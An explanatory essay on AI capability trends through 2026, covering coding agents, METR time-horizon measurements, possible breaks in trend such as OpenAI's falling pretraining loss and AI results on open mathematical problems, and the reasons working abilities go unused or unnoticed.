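Some programmers tried Opus 4.5 and were unimpressed. One commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* had asked Claude Code to add a way for users to resume a session after losing their connection to a server. It could not design a working solution. After the commenter supplied one, it wrote a correct plan but left out the crucial step when implementing it. Automated tests exposed the omission, and Claude Code fixed it when told to reread the plan.

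The commenter thought this showed how far the model was from a human colleague. Someone else could be satisfied with the same result, because the tests revealed the failure and a short instruction was enough to fix it. People's conclusions will depend on whether they want an agent to work unsupervised or expect to guide it.

A more serious objection is that some failures look like successes. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 66 percent of developers named answers that were almost right as their main frustration. Such answers take longer to review, and errors in them are more likely to be missed, both of which raise the reliability threshold. Karpathy still had this complaint after changing his mind, warning that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they could write 1,000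 lines where 100 would do.

O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* argues that writing code was not what held software projects back, and reports that more code now exists but less of it reaches users. This can be true even if every programmer's account is accurate, because delegating a job can save a programmer time without speeding up the rest of the project.

### Two more turning points in 2026

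Willison counts two further inflection points in the year after Opus 4.5. The first came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June, withdrew it after three days because of US export controls and restored access on 1 July. With models of this class, Willison could set a goal, provide the necessary tools and let the model keep trying until it succeeded. Asked to help fix a display fault in a web browser, Fable 5 built its own tools for taking screenshots and recording what the page was doing. In November, Willison gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and the models located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

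These are one enthusiastic user's impressions, and Willison could not decide whether Fable 5.2 marked a fourth inflection point or an incremental improvement. Steadily improving models could produce several such moments in a year without several breakthroughs, because each kind of work has its own threshold and the models would cross these thresholds one after another.

The other turning point, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games. In August, models could build a game that looked good but soon became dull. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Three days later, Willison reassured a conference audience that designing a game people would enjoy was still a human skill. A few weeks after the talk, he asked Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game much more fun, and it succeeded after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing.

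## Breaks in the trend itself, and mathematics in 2026

A model that improves at a constant rate can still surprise people by crossing one threshold after another. But sometimes the rate changes, and forecasts based on the old rate turn out wrong. Such breaks are rare in the history of technology, but several measures of AI have had one since 2024. A lasting change of rate is often hard to distinguish from accumulated progress that arrives all at once.

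### Large jumps in the history of technology

In its early work, AI Impacts had verified only about five advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and it called the base rate of large jumps extremely low. For a larger study published in 2020, its researchers collected suggested cases of abrupt progress, looked for measures with a long enough record, and examined 38 trends. They found ten events clearly worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain.

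Six of the ten events replaced one physical way of doing something with another. Telegraph cables laid in 1858 and 1866 carried messages across the Atlantic far faster than ships, the first non-stop flight did the same for passengers in 1919, and ballistic missiles did it for bombs in 1958. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, and a ceramic discovered in 1987 conducted electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. The other four were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the Paris Gun of the First World War and the George Washington Bridge. These were mostly larger or more powerful versions of things people already knew how to build, and building them depended on someone deciding to pay.

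About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. But people had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the share across technology is probably much lower. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in energy per kilogram at once, but the researchers found no evidence of a jump in energy per dollar.

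None of the ten events involves AI. The earlier work includes a 2007 jump in computer chess, equal to a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts wrote that it would expect more jumps in AI if recent progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure people had already been working to improve.

### How a plateau stores up a jump

One argument for expecting jumps in AI is that extra computing power might bring unusually large gains. AI Impacts replied that, if so, developers would already be using as much as they could afford. A jump would require a sudden opportunity to use more computing power, which a plateau can create.

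Suppose the computing power a developer can afford quadruples every year, and a test score rises by 10 points for each quadrupling the training method can use. Then the method stops benefiting from more computing power, perhaps because larger training runs become unstable. The score stays flat for three years while the affordable computing power grows 64-fold. When somebody fixes the method, the developer can use all of that growth in the next run, and the score rises 30 points in one release.

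The score would seem to jump enormously to someone who fitted a line only to the three flat years, even though it had just returned to the trend from before them. Ideas can accumulate in the same way if researchers test improvements on small models and have to wait for the next large run to combine them.

The two kinds of break look alike at first, but they lead to different forecasts. A developer can use up a backlog only once, and afterwards the score goes back to rising by 10 points a year. If the rate has really changed, the score keeps moving further from the old trend. It can take several more models to tell which has happened.

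### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI agents' abilities is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

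s = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If the agent reaches 80 percent on tasks one-fifth as long, β is about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete 36 percent of four-hour tasks and 12 percent of 20-hour tasks.

These are averages over very different tasks. An early estimate put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

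The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also raised the possibility of a faster rate from 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on only six models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates with more tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the newer estimate |
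|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. For models before 2023, METR reused its old measurements, so the first row partly compares the same data with itself.

Changing the tasks made the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. On the new set, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, respectively.

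The individual estimates are much less certain than the table of doubling times might suggest:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
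| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others from METR's January update.

### Whether the faster rate is real

A shorter doubling time could come from how time horizons are measured instead of from faster progress in the models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

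The easy stretch matters because the best models crossed it just when the trend seemed to speed up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. The horizon doubled about every 80 days over that period, though the easy stretch probably exaggerates the rate. Between February and November 2025, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 113 days on tasks where Fithian's correction makes little difference. That is somewhat slower than growth during the easy stretch, but still much faster than the old rate of one doubling every 196 days. The intervals are too wide for a comparison of two models to establish whether the speedup was real, but it suggests that the measurement explains only part of the change.

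The human times are another possible source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, and for some tasks it uses estimates because nobody finished them under test conditions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less robust, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

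### When the tasks run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. The January set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of them. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success would fall to 50 percent lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

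Suppose a model's horizon depends on its results on ten 16-hour tasks, with β still at 0.86. If it completes five, its horizon is 16 hours. Completing seven raises it to about 43 hours, eight to 80, and nine to 205. One lucky run or one badly written task can therefore more than double the estimated horizon. A real break in the trend would be very hard to see in such estimates, and noise could easily look like one.

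METR responded with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

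### Reasoning training and the timing of the break

The faster growth since 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but Epoch AI lists several changes within the same few months: more computation per answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. The overall scores alone do not show how much each change contributed.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives unused computing power as a possible explanation for the speed-up. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of developers' computation and grew quickly until it used nearly as much as pretraining. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total computing budget. The essay therefore suggests that the speed-up could be a one-time gain that moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

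Later measurements cast some doubt on this estimate but don't refute it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a little less than a year apart, the horizon grew from 1 hour to about 12, or 3.6 doublings. The old rate would have produced 1.8. The extra doublings equal almost a year of progress at the old rate, on top of whatever the models had gained by February 2025. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the surplus is only about four months.

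In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found further evidence by tracking each company separately on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI, whose models took the lead. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled.

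This pattern looks like a new method reaching two companies at different times. As nostalgebraist points out, each company has sped up once, but the industry's best score has not sped up twice and is not rising at four times its original rate.

Others attribute the later break to AI itself. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research and development.

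The difference matters for forecasts because a late switch to reasoning training gives a company one lasting increase in its rate of progress, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising that rate. Nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's similar break in 2024 came when agents were too weak to have caused it. That makes reasoning training a plausible cause at Anthropic too, but it does not rule out help from AI, since agents were much better by late 2025. Outsiders cannot check METR's case properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

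### The fall in OpenAI's loss

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so none of this explains the change in pretraining loss in 2026. In November, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed collection of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), from overfeed.news, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then stayed nearly flat through GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

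A fall from 0.91 to 0.732 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment of code has risen from 40 to 48 percent. The average includes many fragments that any model can predict, so it understates the improvement on harder ones.

Cotra and Denain estimated a sevenfold acceleration from the 13 models OpenAI had listed, leaving out the unreleased one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later work, puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

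The ratio is so large partly because the fitted line before 2026 was so flat. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the unreleased model in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.048 a year, roughly twice the fitted rate before 2026 and less than a third of the rate since. GPT-5.5 also scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in early 2025, so some of the fall in 2026 only matched what a larger and more expensive model had already achieved.

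### Explanations for the fall

In a comment on *gw's Shortform* posted soon after METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was using up a backlog of research and computing power. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, came a new base model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI had another five or six months to do further runs with the computing power it had accumulated. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have discussed it.

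A scaling law can roughly indicate whether a two-year backlog would be large enough. Suppose the loss cannot fall below 0.4 and the exponent α is 0.1. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes about 32 times as much computation. If computation quadruples each year, it grows 16-fold in two years, and a twofold gain in efficiency would supply the rest. But if α is 0.05, the same fall takes about 1,000 times as much computation, and ordinary growth over two years looks too small. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to choose between these cases. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same curve plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

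Anthropic's record offers some support for the backlog explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. A company without a plateau would have less to catch up on. However, the companies measured loss on different collections of text, so nobody can compare the two curves directly.

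AI may also have contributed, though Pachocki expects its larger effect to come later. According to the post, an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. From a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate or about 17 months at the earlier rate, so the timing depends on which explanation is right.

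### Doubts about the measurements

Part of the plateau may come from a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for the tokenizer switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When a tokenizer produces fewer, longer fragments, each one is harder to predict. If the newer tokenizer cut the same code into 5 percent fewer fragments, an unchanged model's loss per fragment would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide more than two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

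The test also covers only code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that can improve pretraining. Training a model on more code would probably improve its predictions of OpenAI's code more than its predictions of other text.

The most puzzling evidence is that two broader measures of ability, the ECI and METR's own index, showed no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll summarises an explanation that three METR researchers suggested in December: models differ in how well they use long written answers, as well as in how well they predict text. Both indexes let models write at length, so getting better at using that freedom can raise scores while the loss stays the same.

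METR's researchers raise the possibility that OpenAI's models improved mostly through reasoning between 2023 and 2025, and that better base models supplied more of the gain in 2026. Overall ability could then keep rising at a steady rate while the sources of improvement changed. This possibility is a good reason not to treat a break in one source of improvement as a break in overall ability.

### Mathematics from school problems to open problems

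Mathematics went from one of AI's best-known weaknesses to one of its most famous successes in about five years:

| Date | Test | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH, a set of competition problems for school students | 7% |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50% |
| September 2024 | MATH | 95% |
| November 2024 | FrontierMath, difficult unpublished problems written by mathematicians | Under 2% |
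| Late 2025 | FrontierMath | About 41% |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points, a silver medal |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points, a gold medal |
| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 42 points |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Results on 372 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proved |

When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH benchmark in 2021, they extrapolated from the effect of model size alone and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40 percent. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50 percent with 540 billion parameters, fewer by a factor of about 10^23. Google had further trained its existing PaLM model on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. Minerva wrote out its steps, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts.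 This was a real break from the trend in model size, caused by new methods that the extrapolation had left out. Scores later rose to 95 percent when OpenAI trained o1 to reason.

Reasoning training and more computation per answer also explain much of the rise in FrontierMath scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, a month after the FrontierMath paper had reported less than 2 percent for existing models. But when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10 percent. For the December result, OpenAI had used a different version of the model and probably much more computation. The announcement makes the progress look like a one-month jump, but publicly available models took most of 2025 to pass 25 percent.

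The best AI systems scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. They gained 7 points, the value of one problem, each year, which is as steady as progress can be on a six-problem test. The progress looked sudden in headlines because the 2024 score was one point short of a gold medal. The systems' methods changed more abruptly than their scores. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contestants' time limit, earlier than many forecasters had expected.

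### The open problems of 2026

OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems, about 9 percent of those it had attempted. The release combined several kinds of sudden progress. OpenAI published the results as a batch, so the release date is weak evidence of when the models found each one. The number of results also depends on how many problems OpenAI tried and how much computation it used. At the same success rate, attempting 100 problems would have produced about nine results.

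Open problems that AI could solve can accumulate until someone tries them, like the unused computing power in the earlier example. Suppose that each year's improvement in models brings another 3 percent of the 4,000 problems within reach. Someone who first tries them all after three years will solve 360 at once, and then about 120 a year. The first total is three times as large as any later one, even though the models improved at a constant rate. If this is part of what happened, the October total is a poor guide to how many problems AI will solve in a normal year.

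A backlog of easy cases is a less convincing explanation for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, because mathematicians had already tried very hard to prove it. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof cannot count as a jump by the definition used here, because a single problem is either proved or not and has no earlier trend. But it is some evidence of how far the hardest results achieved with AI had advanced.

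Olympiad contestants have about an hour and a half per problem on average. If this was the time horizon of the best systems in July 2025, and it then doubled every 89 days, the fastest rate in METR's January update, it would have reached about 67 hours by November 2026. That is less than two weeks of ordinary work, and no sensible estimate of the human effort needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis is that low. Either mathematical ability grew much faster than METR's software trend, or human working time is a bad measure of how hard such problems are for AI. Both are plausible. Fithian found the relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI uneven even for tasks of a few minutes, and an AI system can make far more attempts than a person could.

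Better base models probably contributed to the break. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and gw guesses that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models had fallen steeply in the preceding months, which fits this explanation. But this is only a correlation, because developers were also improving reasoning training and using more computation on each problem. No one knew beforehand that 0.76 would be the relevant value.

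The results continued after the October batch. In early December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, another famous open problem. This continued progress is hard to explain by the timing of one announcement. Most likely, base models improved unusually fast in 2026, large-scale search turned that improvement into proofs, and publishing hundreds of results together made the change look even more sudden.

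OpenAI could test much of this by giving its best model from late 2025 the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of computation. If the older model solved 200, most of the apparent jump came from the scale of the attempt, but if it solved only five, most of it came from better models. Even if the models had improved that much, the break might not extend far beyond mathematics. Because a program can check formal proofs, developers can train models on millions of attempts and discard the failures. The designs for new AI tests that METR's staff rejected had no such automatic check.

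## Why working abilities go unused or unnoticed

News of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would spread within hours. But nobody announces that a model can now reconcile a small firm's accounts, and the people who could use that ability may take months or years to find out. This recognition lag arises because people still judge AI by older models or have no convenient product to try. Other abilities are well known but become useful only after people reorganise their work.

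### Memories of older models

People who give up on a tool after seeing it fail are less likely to notice when it starts to work. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, caught himself making this mistake in late 2025. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes him describing his search for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs. He began the old way, by connecting a measuring tool and reading through the results by hand. A colleague asked Claude to take a snapshot of the program's memory and look for objects that shouldn't be there, and Claude fixed the fault on its first attempt.

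Cherny wrote that something like this happened most weeks. He thought new colleagues, even recent graduates, could use the model most effectively because they had no "legacy memories" of what older models could not do. Few people had used Claude Code more than he had, so if he kept underestimating it, occasional users probably did too.

Users can sensibly stop trying an agent for a while. Suppose a proper test takes three hours, and the agent will start working in about two years, after which it would save its user two hours a week. Testing it every m weeks takes about 312/m hours in total. The user also finds out m/2 weeks late on average, which wastes another m hours. The total is lowest when m is about 18, so even a sensible user would learn of the ability about nine weeks late on average. If the agent would save only ten minutes a week, the best interval is 61 weeks and the average delay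 is seven months. Abilities that help with small or occasional jobs are therefore likely to go unnoticed longest.

People often stop overlooking an ability once somebody else tests it. One colleague's success saves everyone who hears about it three hours of checking, so many people can change their minds at once. This is probably partly why so many programmers took up coding agents within a few weeks of each other.

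### When no product makes an ability easy to reach

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gave most of its users their first chance to try generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since June 2020 through OpenAI's API, a service that lets other programs send text to a model and receive a reply. OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021 and made the instruction-following InstructGPT models the default in January 2022.

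ChatGPT was based on a later model in the same line, which had finished training in early 2022. Jan Leike, who worked on it at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than they were.

ChatGPT's chat interface removed several small obstacles. Anyone could use it free on a web page without writing code or working out how to phrase a request as text for the model to continue. OpenAI had also trained the model on conversations, so a user who got a poor answer could explain what was wrong and ask again. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and the response surprised its staff. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months.

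The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after OpenAI added its first reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. To use one, people had to know which name to choose from a menu. GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a switcher that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model.

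OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a few days later that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. The figure of under 1 percent therefore seems to describe only free users, who also had less access to these models. Even so, the share more than tripled in both groups within days, mostly because people no longer had to choose a model themselves.

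### Reorganising work around the electric motor

People can also recognise an ability and still get little from it until they change how they work. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, four decades after the station opened. Electrification began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably at the same time.

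In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electricity to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines, and otherwise kept the old layout. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others.

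All this required new factories, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked. David found that the growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

Steam also took time to affect the wider economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article published by the IMF (2025), found that it raised British productivity substantially only after 1830. At first, the sectors that used it were too small to make much difference.

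Official statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that companies adopting a new general-purpose technology put a lot of effort into training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts mostly don't count the results as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend two years redesigning how the firm works. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten are building something valuable. If the same 100 employees then produce 130 units a year, statisticians attribute the whole gain to current work and none to the earlier investment. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting such investments related to computer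 hardware and software would have put the level of US productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017.

The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss a technology for poor early results, but it is not a reason to expect good results later, since a firm that wastes two years on a useless redesign goes through the same early dip.

### Sleeping beauties in science

Sometimes the people who could judge an ability never come across it. A bookkeeper is unlikely to read AI papers, and an AI researcher may not know which parts of bookkeeping take the most time. Even researchers in the same field can miss a useful result, as they did with the step-by-step prompt that Reynolds and McDonell published in 2021.

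Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, named the scientific version of this problem in *Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2004). A sleeping beauty is a paper that other researchers hardly cite for years and then suddenly cite a lot. Van Raan identified these papers by setting limits on how long a paper had gone with few citations and how few it had received in that time, so the number he found depended on the limits he chose. Qing Ke and colleagues removed this arbitrary choice in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) by calculating a "beauty coefficient" for every paper.

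They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. They then measure how far the paper fell below that line each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise by one a year from 0 to 10 stays on the line, so B is 0. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 10 in the next, B is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9, or 45. If it got two citations a year in between, B would be 13.5, because the division gives less weight to years when people were already citing the paper.

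Ke and colleagues applied this to 22 million papers and found that delayed recognition varied by degree, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the most extreme cases became important in a discipline other than their own.

A 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on a way to make graphite oxide has one of the highest scores. Its citations began rising sharply around 2007, a few years after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite oxide is a convenient starting material for making graphene-like sheets in quantity. The paper's most important use had not existed for most of the previous half century, so chemists had not necessarily misjudged it. An AI ability can likewise go unused until a tool or another ability makes it useful.

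The coefficient also works only in hindsight. Before a neglected paper reaches its peak year of citations, its score is close to zero, like that of a paper nobody will ever need.

### Access, use and effect in 2026

Surveys of American workplaces show large gaps between having access to AI, using it regularly and changing how work gets done. The employee figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks AI use at work.

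| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US employees, August 2026 | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees, August 2026 | Use it at least a few times a week | 32% |
| US employees, August 2026 | Use it daily | 16% |
| Employees of organisations that have introduced AI, May 2026 | Say it has helped their productivity | 65% |
| Employees of organisations that have introduced AI, May 2026 | Strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done | 14% |

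Use is growing steadily. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 13 percent of employees used AI daily in February 2026. If the share keeps rising by three percentage points every six months, it will reach half in early 2032. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, which is common for new technologies, it would reach half in about 2030. Some industries are far ahead, such as technology, where 44 percent of employees already use AI daily.

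Figures for businesses are lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The share had reached 25 percent by December 2026, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report. These figures count all firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, gives 18 percent of firms around the turn of the year, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

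Part of the apparent doubling in the business series comes from a change in the survey question. The share was around 9 percent in mid-2025. That November, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", which covers more uses (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Effects on profit are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. The measure is crude because it counts a tiny effect the same as a huge one. Profits could also stay flat if competing firms all save money with AI and pass the savings on to customers.

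### More code, few more releases

The gains from AI are easiest to trace in software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

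| Stage of the work | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The team explains the shrinking gains by bottlenecks: people still have to review changes, test the product and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified one-stage version with equal weights, output is

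Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work on it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent, because reviewers would still have the same number of hours.

Users gained even less than the release figures suggest. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and agents could save a lot of work there without a public release. Its data end before the release of Claude Fable 5, which needed less supervision than earlier models.

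Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working designed before AI. Demirer suggests smaller teams and more people at the end of the process, where work now piles up. This would reorganize software work around AI, much as factories were rebuilt around the new motors.

### The "normal technology" argument

Narayanan and Kapoor have built a general theory on such delays. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet and will transform the economy over decades. In their account, researchers first develop an ability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use those products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A faster model mainly speeds up the first stage, so they expect gradual effects even if AI abilities keep improving quickly.

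*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but that does not show how many use it, for how long or for what. The guide points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. This example is less convincing now, since OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but the distinction still holds. Using surveys from late 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI had spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer did after its launch, yet assisted with only 1 to 7 percent of working hours.

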